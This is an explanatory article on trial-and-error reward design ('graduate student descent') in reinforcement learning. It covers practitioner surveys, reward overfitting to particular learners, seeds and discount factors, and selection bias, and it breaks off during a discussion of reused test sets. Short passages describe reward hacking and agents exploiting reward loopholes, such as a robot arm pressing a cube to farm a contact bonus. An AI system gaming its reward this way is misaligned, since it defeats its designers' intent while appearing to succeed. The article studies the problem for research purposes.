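# Graduate student descent in reward design: how tuning rewards by trial and error overfits reinforcement-learning research

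## What is graduate student descent, and why are rewards tuned this way?

Graduate student descent is a joking name in machine learning for improving a system by hand. Someone, typically a graduate student, changes a setting, runs the system, looks at the score and changes something else. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial from numerical rewards, people often adjust the reward itself this way, which is called trial-and-error reward design. A reward adjusted many times against one algorithm, with one group of settings, may suit that combination and do badly elsewhere, in which case researchers say it is overfit.

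### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts in an environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the position of an object), chooses an action (a voltage for each motor) and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one stretch of interaction from start to finish, such as a single attempt to pick up the object.

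The agent does not aim only at the next reward. It learns to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all the rewards in an episode in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. At γ = 0.9, it adds about 0.00003, so the agent has almost no reason to work towards it.

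Before training starts, someone has to set the discount factor γ, the learning rate (how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates) and the amount of random exploration. These settings are called hyperparameters. Strictly speaking, γ is part of the problem definition, not the learner. But Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners typically choose it to make training workable, so we can equally well treat it as a hyperparameter.

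Training also involves chance, because the starting values, the exploration and often the environment are random. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end with quite different scores. This also happens outside reinforcement learning. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of neural networks in which the seed alone produced statistically significant differences between runs of leading methods.

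### The task metric and the training reward

The designer usually has a measure of success in mind that is separate from the reward, called the task metric. For a robot arm, this might be the share of attempts in which it lifts the object. The mathematics doesn't require the training reward to equal the task metric, and in practice the two often differ.

For a robot arm that must lift a cube from a table, the simplest reward copies the metric and gives 1 when the cube leaves the table and 0 on every other step. This reward is called sparse because almost every step returns 0. Early in training the policy moves the motors more or less at random, so to get its first 1 the arm would have to reach the cube, open the gripper around it, close the gripper and rise, all by accident. Until then, an attempt that ends with the gripper a centimetre from the cube returns 0, as does one that ends with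 the arm pointing at the ceiling, so the reward gives the learning algorithm no basis for favouring the closer attempt. Even after a lucky success, the algorithm must still determine which of several hundred motor commands contributed to it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in driving, where much of the value of a drive becomes known only at its end, after minutes or hours of steering.

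A dense reward gives graded feedback along the way. The designer might reward the arm for each centimetre it moves toward the cube, then add a bonus for touching the cube and a larger one for lifting it. Adding reward for helpful intermediate behaviour is called reward shaping. It can let an agent learn a task it otherwise couldn't, but the designer must choose a constant for every added term, and a bad choice can change what the agent learns to do.

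The same reward function can favor different behavior depending on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every step on which the gripper touches the cube and 5 for lifting it. Lifting the cube ends the episode, and there is no time limit. Touching the cube forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 1, so the best policy is to lift the cube at once. At γ = 0.99 it is 10, so the best policy is to keep touching the cube and never lift it.

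*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, describes a trade-off in reward design. Some rewards are easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer wants. Others, such as a binary flag for whether a robot completed its task, match well but may be too sparse to learn from. Most designers settle on a reward somewhere between these extremes, which they find by trial and error.

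### One pass through the loop

With the robot arm, the designer might start with a reward that subtracts the distance from gripper to cube and adds bonuses for contact and height. She picks an algorithm and its hyperparameters, often whatever worked last time, and trains an agent, which may take hours. The task metric shows that the arm lifts the cube in 4% of attempts, and a video shows it pressing the cube into the table, where it earns the contact bonus and nothing goes wrong. She cuts the contact bonus to a tenth of its size and trains again. Now the arm hovers. She makes the distance term steeper near the cube and keeps adjusting the reward until the success rate is good enough or the deadline arrives.

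*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses a language model, instead of a person, to tune rewards by trial and error. The paper prints one reward together with its later edits, which any human designer would recognise. In the task, a robot hand should turn an object to a target orientation. One edit raises a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30. Another replaces the raw distance between fingertips and object with a capped exponential function of that distance. A third adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The final reward weights the terms for rotation, distance and spin at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. These figures are the ones the search had reached when it stopped, and no theory supplies them.

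### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this search a formal statement. Their interest was in animals, and in why evolution should have equipped them to find some things rewarding that do nothing directly for survival, so they wrote of "fitness" where an engineer would write of a task metric. In the engineer's terms, the problem is to find

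R* = argmax over R of E[ M(τ) ], where τ comes from the policy π(R, D)

R ranges over the candidate reward functions. D is the learner and its setup: an algorithm, its hyperparameters and the environments in which it trains. π(R, D) is the policy this learner produces when trained on R, τ is a record of the resulting behaviour, and M(τ) is that record's score on the task metric. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average score when the learner trains on it and its behaviour is scored with M, not R. Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole lifetime, including its poor early performance, so in their version a reward also scores higher if it speeds up learning.

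The formula includes the learner, so the best reward depends on the learner. If a learner always found the perfect policy for whatever reward it received, and the task metric could be written as a step-by-step reward, then no reward could beat the metric and nobody would need to tune anything. Real learners fall short of this in different ways. A tuned reward compensates for a particular learner's weaknesses, and there is no general reason to expect it to suit another learner.

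The formula also explains why people tune rewards by trial and error. Ma and colleagues, who take their version of the problem from a 2010 paper by Singh and others, specify that the designer can access the task metric only by evaluating policies. The designer therefore can't tell how good a reward is from its code, and has to train an agent on it to find out.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the idea in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Its fitness rises by one for each step it is not hungry, and drinking itself adds no fitness. They searched through 3,240 reward functions that each assigned a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They scored each function by the average fitness of agents that lived for 75,000 steps and learned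 by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much return each action will bring in each state.

Many of these rewards beat every reward that depended on hunger alone. The best gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. It penalized a hungry agent an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst does not directly count toward fitness. Only extra penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 did better than ignoring thirst, and some rewards made relieving thirst so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

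The most literal reward, a positive number when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues' presumed explanation has more to do with the learner than with the task. Their agents began with value estimates close to zero, so under negative rewards, an action an agent had tried soon looked worse than one it had not, and the agent explored. A reward that never falls below zero does not encourage this exploration. If they are right, an agent with another method of exploring might have needed a different reward. The experiment does not settle this, since it used one algorithm and one discount factor, 0.99, and scored each reward at whichever learning rate and exploration rate suited it best.

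### Where the phrase comes from

The term plays on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, in which a computer calculates which direction reduces the error and takes a small step that way. The graduate student also makes small changes, but without calculating which ones will help.

Wiktionary's oldest quotation for *graduate student descent* is a tweet from 6 April 2011 in which Kat Scott explains the phrase as "Optimization through graduate student tweaking." The entry attributes the coinage to the computer scientist David McAllester on second-hand evidence: a December 2011 slide in which Nicolas Pinto credits him with the line, and a 2015 tweet in which Tim Vieira recalls getting "Graduate Descent" from him in 2011. Wiktionary defines the phrase only as the manual, ad hoc choice of hyperparameters. Jamieson still uses it in that sense in *Hyperband*, a set of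 slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, where it appears on a diagram of someone trying one pair of settings after another, each requiring a full training run.

Gencoglu and colleagues used the term more critically in 2019. The "HARK" in their paper's title stands for hypothesising after the results are known. They describe a laboratory that assigns the search over network designs and hyperparameters to several students, who start from a baseline or an earlier record-holder and try modifications without a sound hypothesis. When a change brings a marginal gain, the students continue in that direction until they reach a local optimum, "often a publishable result", and then construct an explanation for it. Gencoglu and colleagues were writing as practitioners about their own field, and they did not count how often this happens.

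The term "graduate student descent" extends easily from hyperparameters to rewards, since a dense reward is also full of constants that somebody must set before training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward, and adds in a footnote that people sometimes jokingly call this graduate student descent. Unlike changing the learning rate, though, changing the reward may give the agent a different goal, as with the finger on the cube.

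### What the textbooks advise

The standard textbooks advise against much of this. In their introduction to reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward should communicate to the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues, who quote the line, take it to imply that a reward function should encode the task metric and nothing else. In chess, the agent would be rewarded for winning and never for capturing a piece. Knox and colleagues find nearly the same rule in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. They also report that Sutton and Barto would rather put knowledge about good behaviour in the agent's initial policy or in its initial estimates of how good each state is.

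The driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues reviewed illustrate the case for the rule. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty on lane changes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver, when changing lanes matters most.

But the rule gives the designer of the grasping robot little practical help, because her reward is already correct and her agent learns nothing from it. Knox and colleagues count only four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's book that discuss how to design a reward when no performance metric is known. The rule would also forbid the thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found, because it addresses how the agent should reach its goal, yet their agents did better with it. Following the rule keeps the reward faithful to the task, but the aim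 of reward design is to get the best result from a given learner, and an imperfect learner may do better with a reward that breaks the rule.

Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto make an exception to their own rule. For an agent called Dyna-Q+, they replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. An action's apparent reward grows the longer it goes untried, so the agent retries it to check whether the environment has changed. The exception is mild because the bonus applies only to updates the agent computes from its own model of the environment, but κ is still a hyperparameter in the reward that someone has to choose.

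## How common is trial-and-error reward design?

Most people who write reward functions appear to tune them by trial and error. The evidence comes mainly from two small studies: a survey of practitioners and a review of papers on autonomous driving. Brad Knox, Alessandro Allievi and Peter Stone worked on both, so they are not fully independent. Neither measured how many versions of a reward people try before settling on one.

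### A survey of 24 practitioners

Booth and colleagues invited practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities to take a survey. They offered a raffle for a $15 gift card and accepted only people who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of the 24 who completed the survey, 12 had most recently written a reward for a robotics task and 8 for a gridworld, a simple simulated board like the one in the hunger and thirst experiment.

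Twenty-two people answered yes to the question "Did you use trial-and-error to refine your reward function?" and 2 answered no, which gives the paper's figure of 92%. If these people were a random sample of everyone who designs rewards, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 99%. But they were volunteers from four institutions, and Booth and colleagues do not say how many people they invited.

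The question was also loose. Someone who changed one constant once and someone who trained 200 agents on 200 different rewards could both truthfully answer yes. There was little room for under-reporting, since 22 of 24 said yes, though some people may have been reluctant to admit to tuning because the standard textbooks discourage much of it. The survey is decent evidence that people rarely keep their first reward, but it provides almost no information about how much tuning they do.

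The survey's screening also excluded the many researchers who never write a reward. They train on a benchmark, a standard environment that comes with its own reward function, known as the reference reward. Whoever wrote that reward may well have tuned it. Even among the 24 respondents, who do write rewards, 15 drew on somebody else's reward function for their first version. Any edits they made were in addition to the earlier author's tuning, which they may not have known about.

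Booth and colleagues also asked how people judged their rewards and what they did when the agent behaved badly. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | Respondents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Judged the reward by watching the agent after training | 18 |
| Judged it by plotting a performance metric over training | 15 |
| Judged it by watching the agent during training | 12 |
| Judged it by plotting the return from the reward they were editing | 6 |
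| Changed the reward because performance had levelled off too low | 13 |
| Changed the algorithm or a hyperparameter for the same reason | 11 |
| Changed the reward to close a loophole the agent had found | 7 |

The last three rows cover different kinds of trial and error. A designer who closes a loophole is correcting which behaviour gets rewarded. Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate to revise a reward when the designer has learned something from the agent's behaviour about what the task metric should be. A designer who edits the reward because learning has stalled may instead be fitting it to one learner, and this was the more common reason in the survey. At least four people must have changed both the reward and the learner after performance levelled off, since the two counts, 13 and 11, add up to 24 and four respondents reported no suboptimal behaviour. These people's final rewards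 and learners had been adjusted to each other.

The six people who plotted the return used a measure that changes with every edit to the reward. Doubling every constant in the reward doubles the return, even if the agent behaves the same.

### Nineteen papers on autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues started from published work instead. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving they could find at the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues closer to autonomous driving. They picked ten of these 19 for close study (arbitrarily, by their own account) and wrote to the authors for details the papers lacked.

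For eight papers in the group of ten, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their reward. All eight teams used some version of the same process, in which they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

Booth and colleagues later overstated the result when they wrote that all of the surveyed publications had reported trial and error. The reports came from correspondence with the researchers behind 8 of the 19 papers. Knox and colleagues did not pursue the other nine papers in the same detail, because the patterns in the first ten were so consistent. Still, eight out of eight is hard to attribute to chance. If only half of all such teams tuned their rewards this way, eight teams picked at random would all say so about once in 256 tries. The larger uncertainty is whether driving resembles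 other applications. A driving reward has to combine progress, safety, comfort and obeying the law in one number, with no obvious way to weigh them against each other, so driving may need more tuning than a task with a single clear goal.

Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice is widespread in other fields too, but they base this on informal conversations with researchers. The survey supports this better because its respondents worked on robots, games and gridworlds. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox presents the two results together and calls trial and error "the norm". That seems fair for people who write their own rewards.

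Knox and colleagues also looked for reward shaping in the 19 rewards. They were confident that 13 included it and four did not, and they found the other two debatable. They mostly had to judge this from the reward itself. Of the eight closely studied papers with shaping, only two acknowledged it, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward. A similar share of survey respondents, 15 of 24, said they had shaped their reward.

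People also use trial and error to design rewards that have no shaping terms, as did two of the eight teams that described trial and error. One was Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections where it could not see all the traffic. Their agent received −0.01 on every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. None of these terms rewards a particular way of driving, but the designers still had to decide how many successful crossings a collision should cancel out, because the task does not determine that number. In the survey, six people said they had not shaped their reward, and at least four of them had used trial and error.

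### What published papers leave out

Only one of the ten closely studied papers, by Liang and colleagues (2018), fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end an episode. Knox and colleagues asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details, which the authors did not always know. The first author of the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, could say only that he suspected the discount factor was 0.99. The first author of another paper did not know how much simulated time one step represented. These details matter because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as with the arm and the cube. A reader of most of these papers could not have reconstructed the final learning problem, let alone the earlier ones.

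Rejected rewards leave little record. Each edit usually overwrites a line or two of code, and authors have nothing to report from a failed training run. The final reward then appears in the paper's task description, where readers expect a statement of the problem rather than the result of a search.

The CARLA reward gives a weight of 1 to the distance gained along the route, 0.05 to the change in speed, −0.00002 to the change in collision damage, and −2 to changes in how far the car overlaps the sidewalk or the opposite lane. The team that designed it is among the eight that told Knox and colleagues they had used trial and error. A reader can't tell from the published weights whether 0.05 was the second value the team tried or the fiftieth.

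Jaritz and colleagues (2018) come closest to an exception. They trained an agent to drive in a racing game and published four reward functions. One depends only on speed along the road, and the other three, which are their own, also depend on the car's position on it. But they may have tried others before choosing these four to compare.

Knox and colleagues suspect trial and error whenever a paper presents a reward without explaining where it came from. The eight replies make this a reasonable guess, but readers cannot confirm it from the paper itself. They also found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suggest that the designers had already caught and removed them during tuning. If so, the designers also produced much worse rewards that were never published, and counting flaws in published rewards will underestimate how often a first attempt goes wrong.

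### How many versions do people try?

Later papers often repeat that reward design proceeds by trial and error, but they mostly rely on the same two studies. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, calls the manual, iterative process traditional and cites both. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites Booth and colleagues. These works show that specialists still find the description accurate, but they don't include new counts of how common the practice is.

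Training time limits how many versions of a reward a designer can try. If each run takes a night, a designer with one machine can try about 30 in a month. A designer with a fast simulator and many processors could try far more, so the number probably varies widely between projects.

The best available count comes from Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a standard environment in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, learned which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied that the reward agreed with the expert. After every change, they saw the return their reward gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well the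 reward's rankings matched the expert's preferences.

The participants made between 5 and 89 changes, averaging 50 without the score and 44 with it. More changes did not reliably produce a better reward. When Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on the finished rewards, the agents never landed on the pad with a reward that had been changed 79 times, but always did with one that had been changed 5 times. The participant who made 5 changes had the score and the one who made 79 did not, but another participant with the score made 16 changes and also ended with no landings.

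These figures do not transfer directly to a research project, because nobody trained an agent between changes. Each change took participants seconds rather than hours, which would encourage them to make more. But they worked on one fairly simple task, while a research team may return to the same reward for months. Muslimani and colleagues say they left training out because it takes too long for an interactive study, and this may be a large part of why there are so few counts of revisions made with training in between. Booth and colleagues observed experts training agents on their own rewards, but in a gridworld and for about an hour. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), another study with 11 practitioners, participants chose between finished reward functions, so there are no revisions to count.

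Accounts from working teams are vaguer still. GT Sophy is an agent that races cars in the video game *Gran Turismo* at a superhuman level. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes GT Sophy's reward as "meticulously designed over time" with help from reinforcement-learning experts and game designers, but the description does not include the number of versions. The paper does give exact numbers for the software that competed with this hand-written reward. In each of four rounds, the software generated ten rewards and trained agents on five of them, for a total of 40 candidates, 20 of which were used in training. The software needs these settings in order to run, so reporting them takes no extra work, whereas a human team would have to deliberately keep a log.

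*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that researchers who tune by hand can keep such a log. The researchers were tuning a method for generating rewards, not a reward itself, but they worked in much the same way, changing one design choice at a time and keeping what helped. They report trying 24 configurations on four robot-manipulation tasks and stopping when the last one beat their starting point by more than 0.2 in benchmark score. Readers can take those 24 attempts into account when judging the gain. The *Gran Turismo* comparison gives no such count for its hand-written reward, only the phrase "over time".

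## What does it mean for a reward to be overfit, and why does repeated trial cause it?

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit when it beats some alternative in the setups where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative over a wider range of setups. Trying fifty rewards and keeping the best one does no harm if that reward also works best wherever people later use it. Repeated trial can produce an overfit reward in more than one way, and extra training runs help with only some of them.

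### The definition

Booth and colleagues use the term learning context for one combination of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment without its reward function. Write J(r, D) for the average score on the task metric when agents train on reward r in contexts drawn from D. (D now covers a whole range of setups, where earlier it stood for a single learner.) If D₁ is the handful of contexts the designer used, then r₁ is overfit to D₁ when there is another reward r₂ such that

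J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁) and J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D)

This definition adapts one from supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers. There, a model is overfit if it performs better than another model on the training examples but worse on new ones, usually a test set not used in training. The version for rewards replaces the model with a reward and the examples with learning contexts.

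The table shows invented success rates for two rewards, with the three contexts equally common in D.

| Context | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, γ = 0.99 (the designer's own) | 90% | 80% |
| Algorithm A, γ = 0.9 | 40% | 75% |
| Algorithm B, γ = 0.99 | 35% | 70% |
| Average over all three | 55% | 75% |

The designer sees only the first row, so she keeps r₁. But r₂ is better by 20 points over all three contexts, so r₁ is overfit.

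This result depends on how common each context is. If the designer's context made up more than about 78% of D, with the other two sharing the rest equally, r₁ would have the higher average, and comparing it with r₂ would no longer show that r₁ is overfit. Someone publishing a benchmark should care much more about the other rows than someone building one robot with one learner, who may not care about them. There is no agreed list of contexts that every reward should suit, so a claim that a reward is overfit is incomplete unless it specifies the contexts.

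A drop in score is also not enough to show overfitting, which requires the order of the two rewards to reverse. Both rewards score lower outside the first row, but if r₁ had stayed ahead everywhere, we would conclude only that the other contexts were harder.

Booth and colleagues suspect that a designer who has tested a reward with one algorithm will next change the hyperparameters rather than the algorithm. If so, successive trials are not independent draws from D, and their definition does not account for this. A designer who has tested a reward at five learning rates may think she has tested it widely, even though she has used only one algorithm.

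### Invalid rewards and reward hacking

An overfit reward can still describe the task correctly. A reward is an invalid task specification when its optimal policy, the one a perfect learner would follow, is not the behaviour the designer wanted. For example, the aim in the hunger and thirst grid is to eat. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for any state in which the agent has eaten, a perfect learner would walk to the water and drink for the rest of the episode.

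A reward can have either fault without the other. The optimal policy for r₁ in the table might be exactly what the designer wanted, even if algorithm B fails to find it. Conversely, an invalid reward may score well for months because the learner is too weak to find the behaviour it favours.

The two faults can overlap when the discount factor changes. Suppose a designer tuned the earlier cube reward at γ = 0.9, where lifting is the best policy. The reward is overfit to that value and becomes invalid at 0.99.

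In reward hacking, an agent collects a high return from a fixed reward without doing the task. This can happen in a single training run, whereas identifying overfitting requires comparing rewards across contexts. When a reward fails with a new learner, comparing the return with the task metric helps distinguish the two. If the return is high and the success rate is low, the agent has probably found a loophole. If both are low, the agent has not learned to earn the reward, and the next thing to check is whether the same learner does better with a different reward.

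### Luck with seeds

Suppose a designer tries 20 rewards that are all equally good, each with a true average score of 50 points. She trains three agents on each, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average of three runs then has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. She keeps the reward with the highest average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest of 20 such averages is about 1.87 standard deviations above the true mean. The reward she keeps therefore has an expected measured score of about 60.8, which is 10.8 points above its true average because of luck.

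The same calculation gives the expected excess for other numbers of rewards and seeds.

| Rewards tried | 1 seed each | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 10.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

The excess grows quickly over the first few rewards tried and slowly after that. Going from 5 to 100 rewards roughly doubles it.

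Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect maximization bias. They discuss it for hyperparameters, but the argument applies whenever people pick the option with the best noisy average. A researcher can report higher scores for the same algorithm just by testing more settings.

Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds removes the excess, because the new runs played no part in the choice and their expected average is 50. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable place to start but note that it ignores the uncertainty in the choice itself. If one reward is truly 5 points better than another and each gets three runs, the worse reward scores higher about 27% of the time. The designer then uses fresh seeds to get an accurate score for the wrong reward.

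Real scores can be far from normally distributed. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of the agents did very badly. A researcher who runs ten agents will miss this failure about 60% of the time. A researcher who runs three will miss it about 86% of the time, and in the other 14% of cases might reject a good reward because one seed went wrong.

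Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how much tuning on a few seeds can mislead, again with hyperparameters. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum task where lower scores are better, an automatic search method called DEHB found settings that averaged 71 on the one seed used for tuning and 341 on ten new seeds. Tuning on five seeds did not help, as the averages were 79 on those seeds and 465 on new ones. Random search did better, averaging 78 on the tuning seed and 137 on new seeds when it used one seed for tuning, and 88 and 99 when it used three.

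Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. Each search also had a budget of only ten full training runs, which made it hard to recover from a bad choice. We should not expect the same gaps in a search over rewards, but researchers also choose reward weights by training and comparing, so the same risk exists.

Booth and colleagues' definition of overfitting doesn't strictly cover luck with seeds. J is a true average over all seeds, so a reward that won by luck may have no real advantage even in the context where the designer tuned it. The definition can cover luck if we count the seed as part of the context. The designer has then tuned on three contexts and hopes the result will hold for all the others.

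### A real match with one learner

Suppose the designer can afford a thousand seeds for every reward. Luck all but disappears, yet the winner can still be overfit, because a reward may truly suit one learner and not another. Q-learning is simple enough to show how this happens when it stores its estimates in a table. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

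Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. All estimates start at zero. The agent explores using ε-greedy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate.

If every reward is multiplied by 10, the first update's estimate, αr, is also 10 times larger. Every later update combines a reward and old estimates that are all 10 times larger, so its result is 10 times larger too. The ε-greedy rule depends only on which estimate is highest, so with the same seed, the agent takes exactly the same actions throughout training. The same is true for any other positive constant.

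As an intuitive example, Booth and colleagues speculate that rewards of high magnitude might keep an agent from converging when the learning rate is high. This cannot happen with the learner just described, but it is more plausible for neural networks. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) considers a method that adjusts a policy network directly. Multiplying the reward by k also multiplies each adjustment by k, so the designer has to divide the learning rate by k to compensate. Scaling the reward by a factor of 10 could decide whether the network learns, even though it makes no difference to the tabular learner.

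Shifting the rewards does affect the table. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every reward in a task that never ends. The true value of every action falls by 1/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. But suppose the agent is in a state with two untried actions, left and right, neither of which leads to a nearby payoff. Both estimates start at 0. With α = 0.1, going left once lowers the estimate for left to −0.1, so the agent goes right next time. Singh and colleagues suspected this effect in the hunger and thirst grid. It leads the agent to explore the whole environment without random actions.

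With the original rewards, both estimates would have stayed at 0, so the agent would have had no reason to prefer the action it had not tried. If the designer had added 1 instead, the estimate for left would have risen to 0.1. The agent would have kept going left and tried right only when the ε-greedy rule picked it at random.

Sun and colleagues show that shifting the reward is equivalent to changing the starting estimates. Subtracting 1 from every reward produces the same behaviour as keeping the rewards unchanged and starting every estimate higher by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In their maze, the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 only at the opposite corner. A negative shift made Q-learning reach the goal much more reliably early in training and beat a standard method that encourages visits to rarely seen states. *On the Importance of Reward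 Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses the same explanation for a neural network that learns to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm.

A designer who works with this learner will find that a penalty helps, but it helps because the estimates start at zero. A colleague whose code starts them at 100 has little to gain from the penalty, because her agent explores thoroughly without it. If her episodes end when the agent completes the task, a constant penalty also gives the agent a reason to finish sooner, so it changes the goal as well as the exploration.

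The discount factor can also create a match, even without any learning. A payoff of 1 that is nine steps away is worth 0.91 to the agent now at γ = 0.99, 0.13 at γ = 0.8, and 0.002 at γ = 0.5. Booth and colleagues used these three discount factors, and the food and water can be nine steps apart in the smaller of their two grids.

Suppose the designer also adds a bonus of 0.02 for every step the agent stays where it is. As with the cube, the agent can either collect the bonus forever, for a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − γ), or walk to the payoff and end the episode.

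| Discount factor | Walking to the payoff | Staying for the bonus | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 2.00 | Stay |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Walk |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.04 | Stay |

At γ = 0.8 the bonus is harmless, so a designer who tunes only at that value would have no reason to remove it. At 0.99 the small bonuses add up to more than the payoff, and at 0.5 the payoff is so far away that discounting leaves little of its value. Running more seeds at 0.8 will not reveal either problem, because nothing in the calculation is random.

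Experiments with hyperparameters also suggest that extra seeds cannot make up for tuning on too few environments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes sets of 10,000 simulated experiments in which a researcher chooses hyperparameters on some of six environments and then tests them on all six. Even with 100 seeds for every setting, the conclusions varied notably more when the researcher tuned on two environments than on three.

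### Edits that respond to earlier scores

The calculation with 20 equally good rewards assumed that the designer wrote them all before seeing any score. In practice, she writes the second reward after seeing the first one's results. Statisticians call this adaptivity, and it can greatly increase the effect of luck.

Suppose a researcher always trains with the same three seeds and thinks of 20 small edits to the reward that make no real difference. On those seeds, each edit moves the score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If she tests each edit separately against the original reward and adopts only the best, her expected gain is about 3.7 points. If she instead tries the edits one after another and keeps each one that raises the score, each adds 0.8 points on average, for a total of about 16. With new seeds, the expected gain would be zero in both cases.

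This example assumes that the effects of the edits add up, which may not hold. In reinforcement learning, a tiny change early in training can lead the agent to very different experiences. Each edit is then effectively a new random draw, and the total excess is closer to that from picking the best of 20 separate rewards. Real projects probably fall between these cases, depending on how sensitive training is to small changes.

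Adaptivity also makes it harder to guarantee anything about the result. Over 20 decisions to keep or discard an edit, the designer trained agents on only 20 new rewards, but different scores could have led her to any of about a million. A guarantee that holds regardless of her scores has to cover all of them, which is why the theoretical bounds on repeated tuning are so pessimistic.

Repeated trials fit the reward to the designer's algorithm as well as to her seeds. When the robot arm hovered above the cube, she made the distance term steeper near the cube. With another algorithm, the arm might never have hovered, or it might have knocked the cube off the table, and she would have made a different edit. After twenty rounds, her reward contains corrections for twenty failures of one algorithm. These corrections are real improvements for that algorithm, so they hold up on new seeds, but there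 is no particular reason to expect them to help another algorithm.

### Does the evidence on reused test sets apply to rewards?

Image classification gives some reason to think that repeated tuning does less harm than this suggests. For nearly a decade, researchers adjusted their models after checking them against the same public test images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) distinguishes overfitting to the training images from overfitting to the test set, which happens when people base design choices on test scores. Tuning a reward is closer to overfitting a test set, since the designer chooses the reward using the same score she later reports.

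In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If years of tuning had overfit the later models to the old test images, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones.

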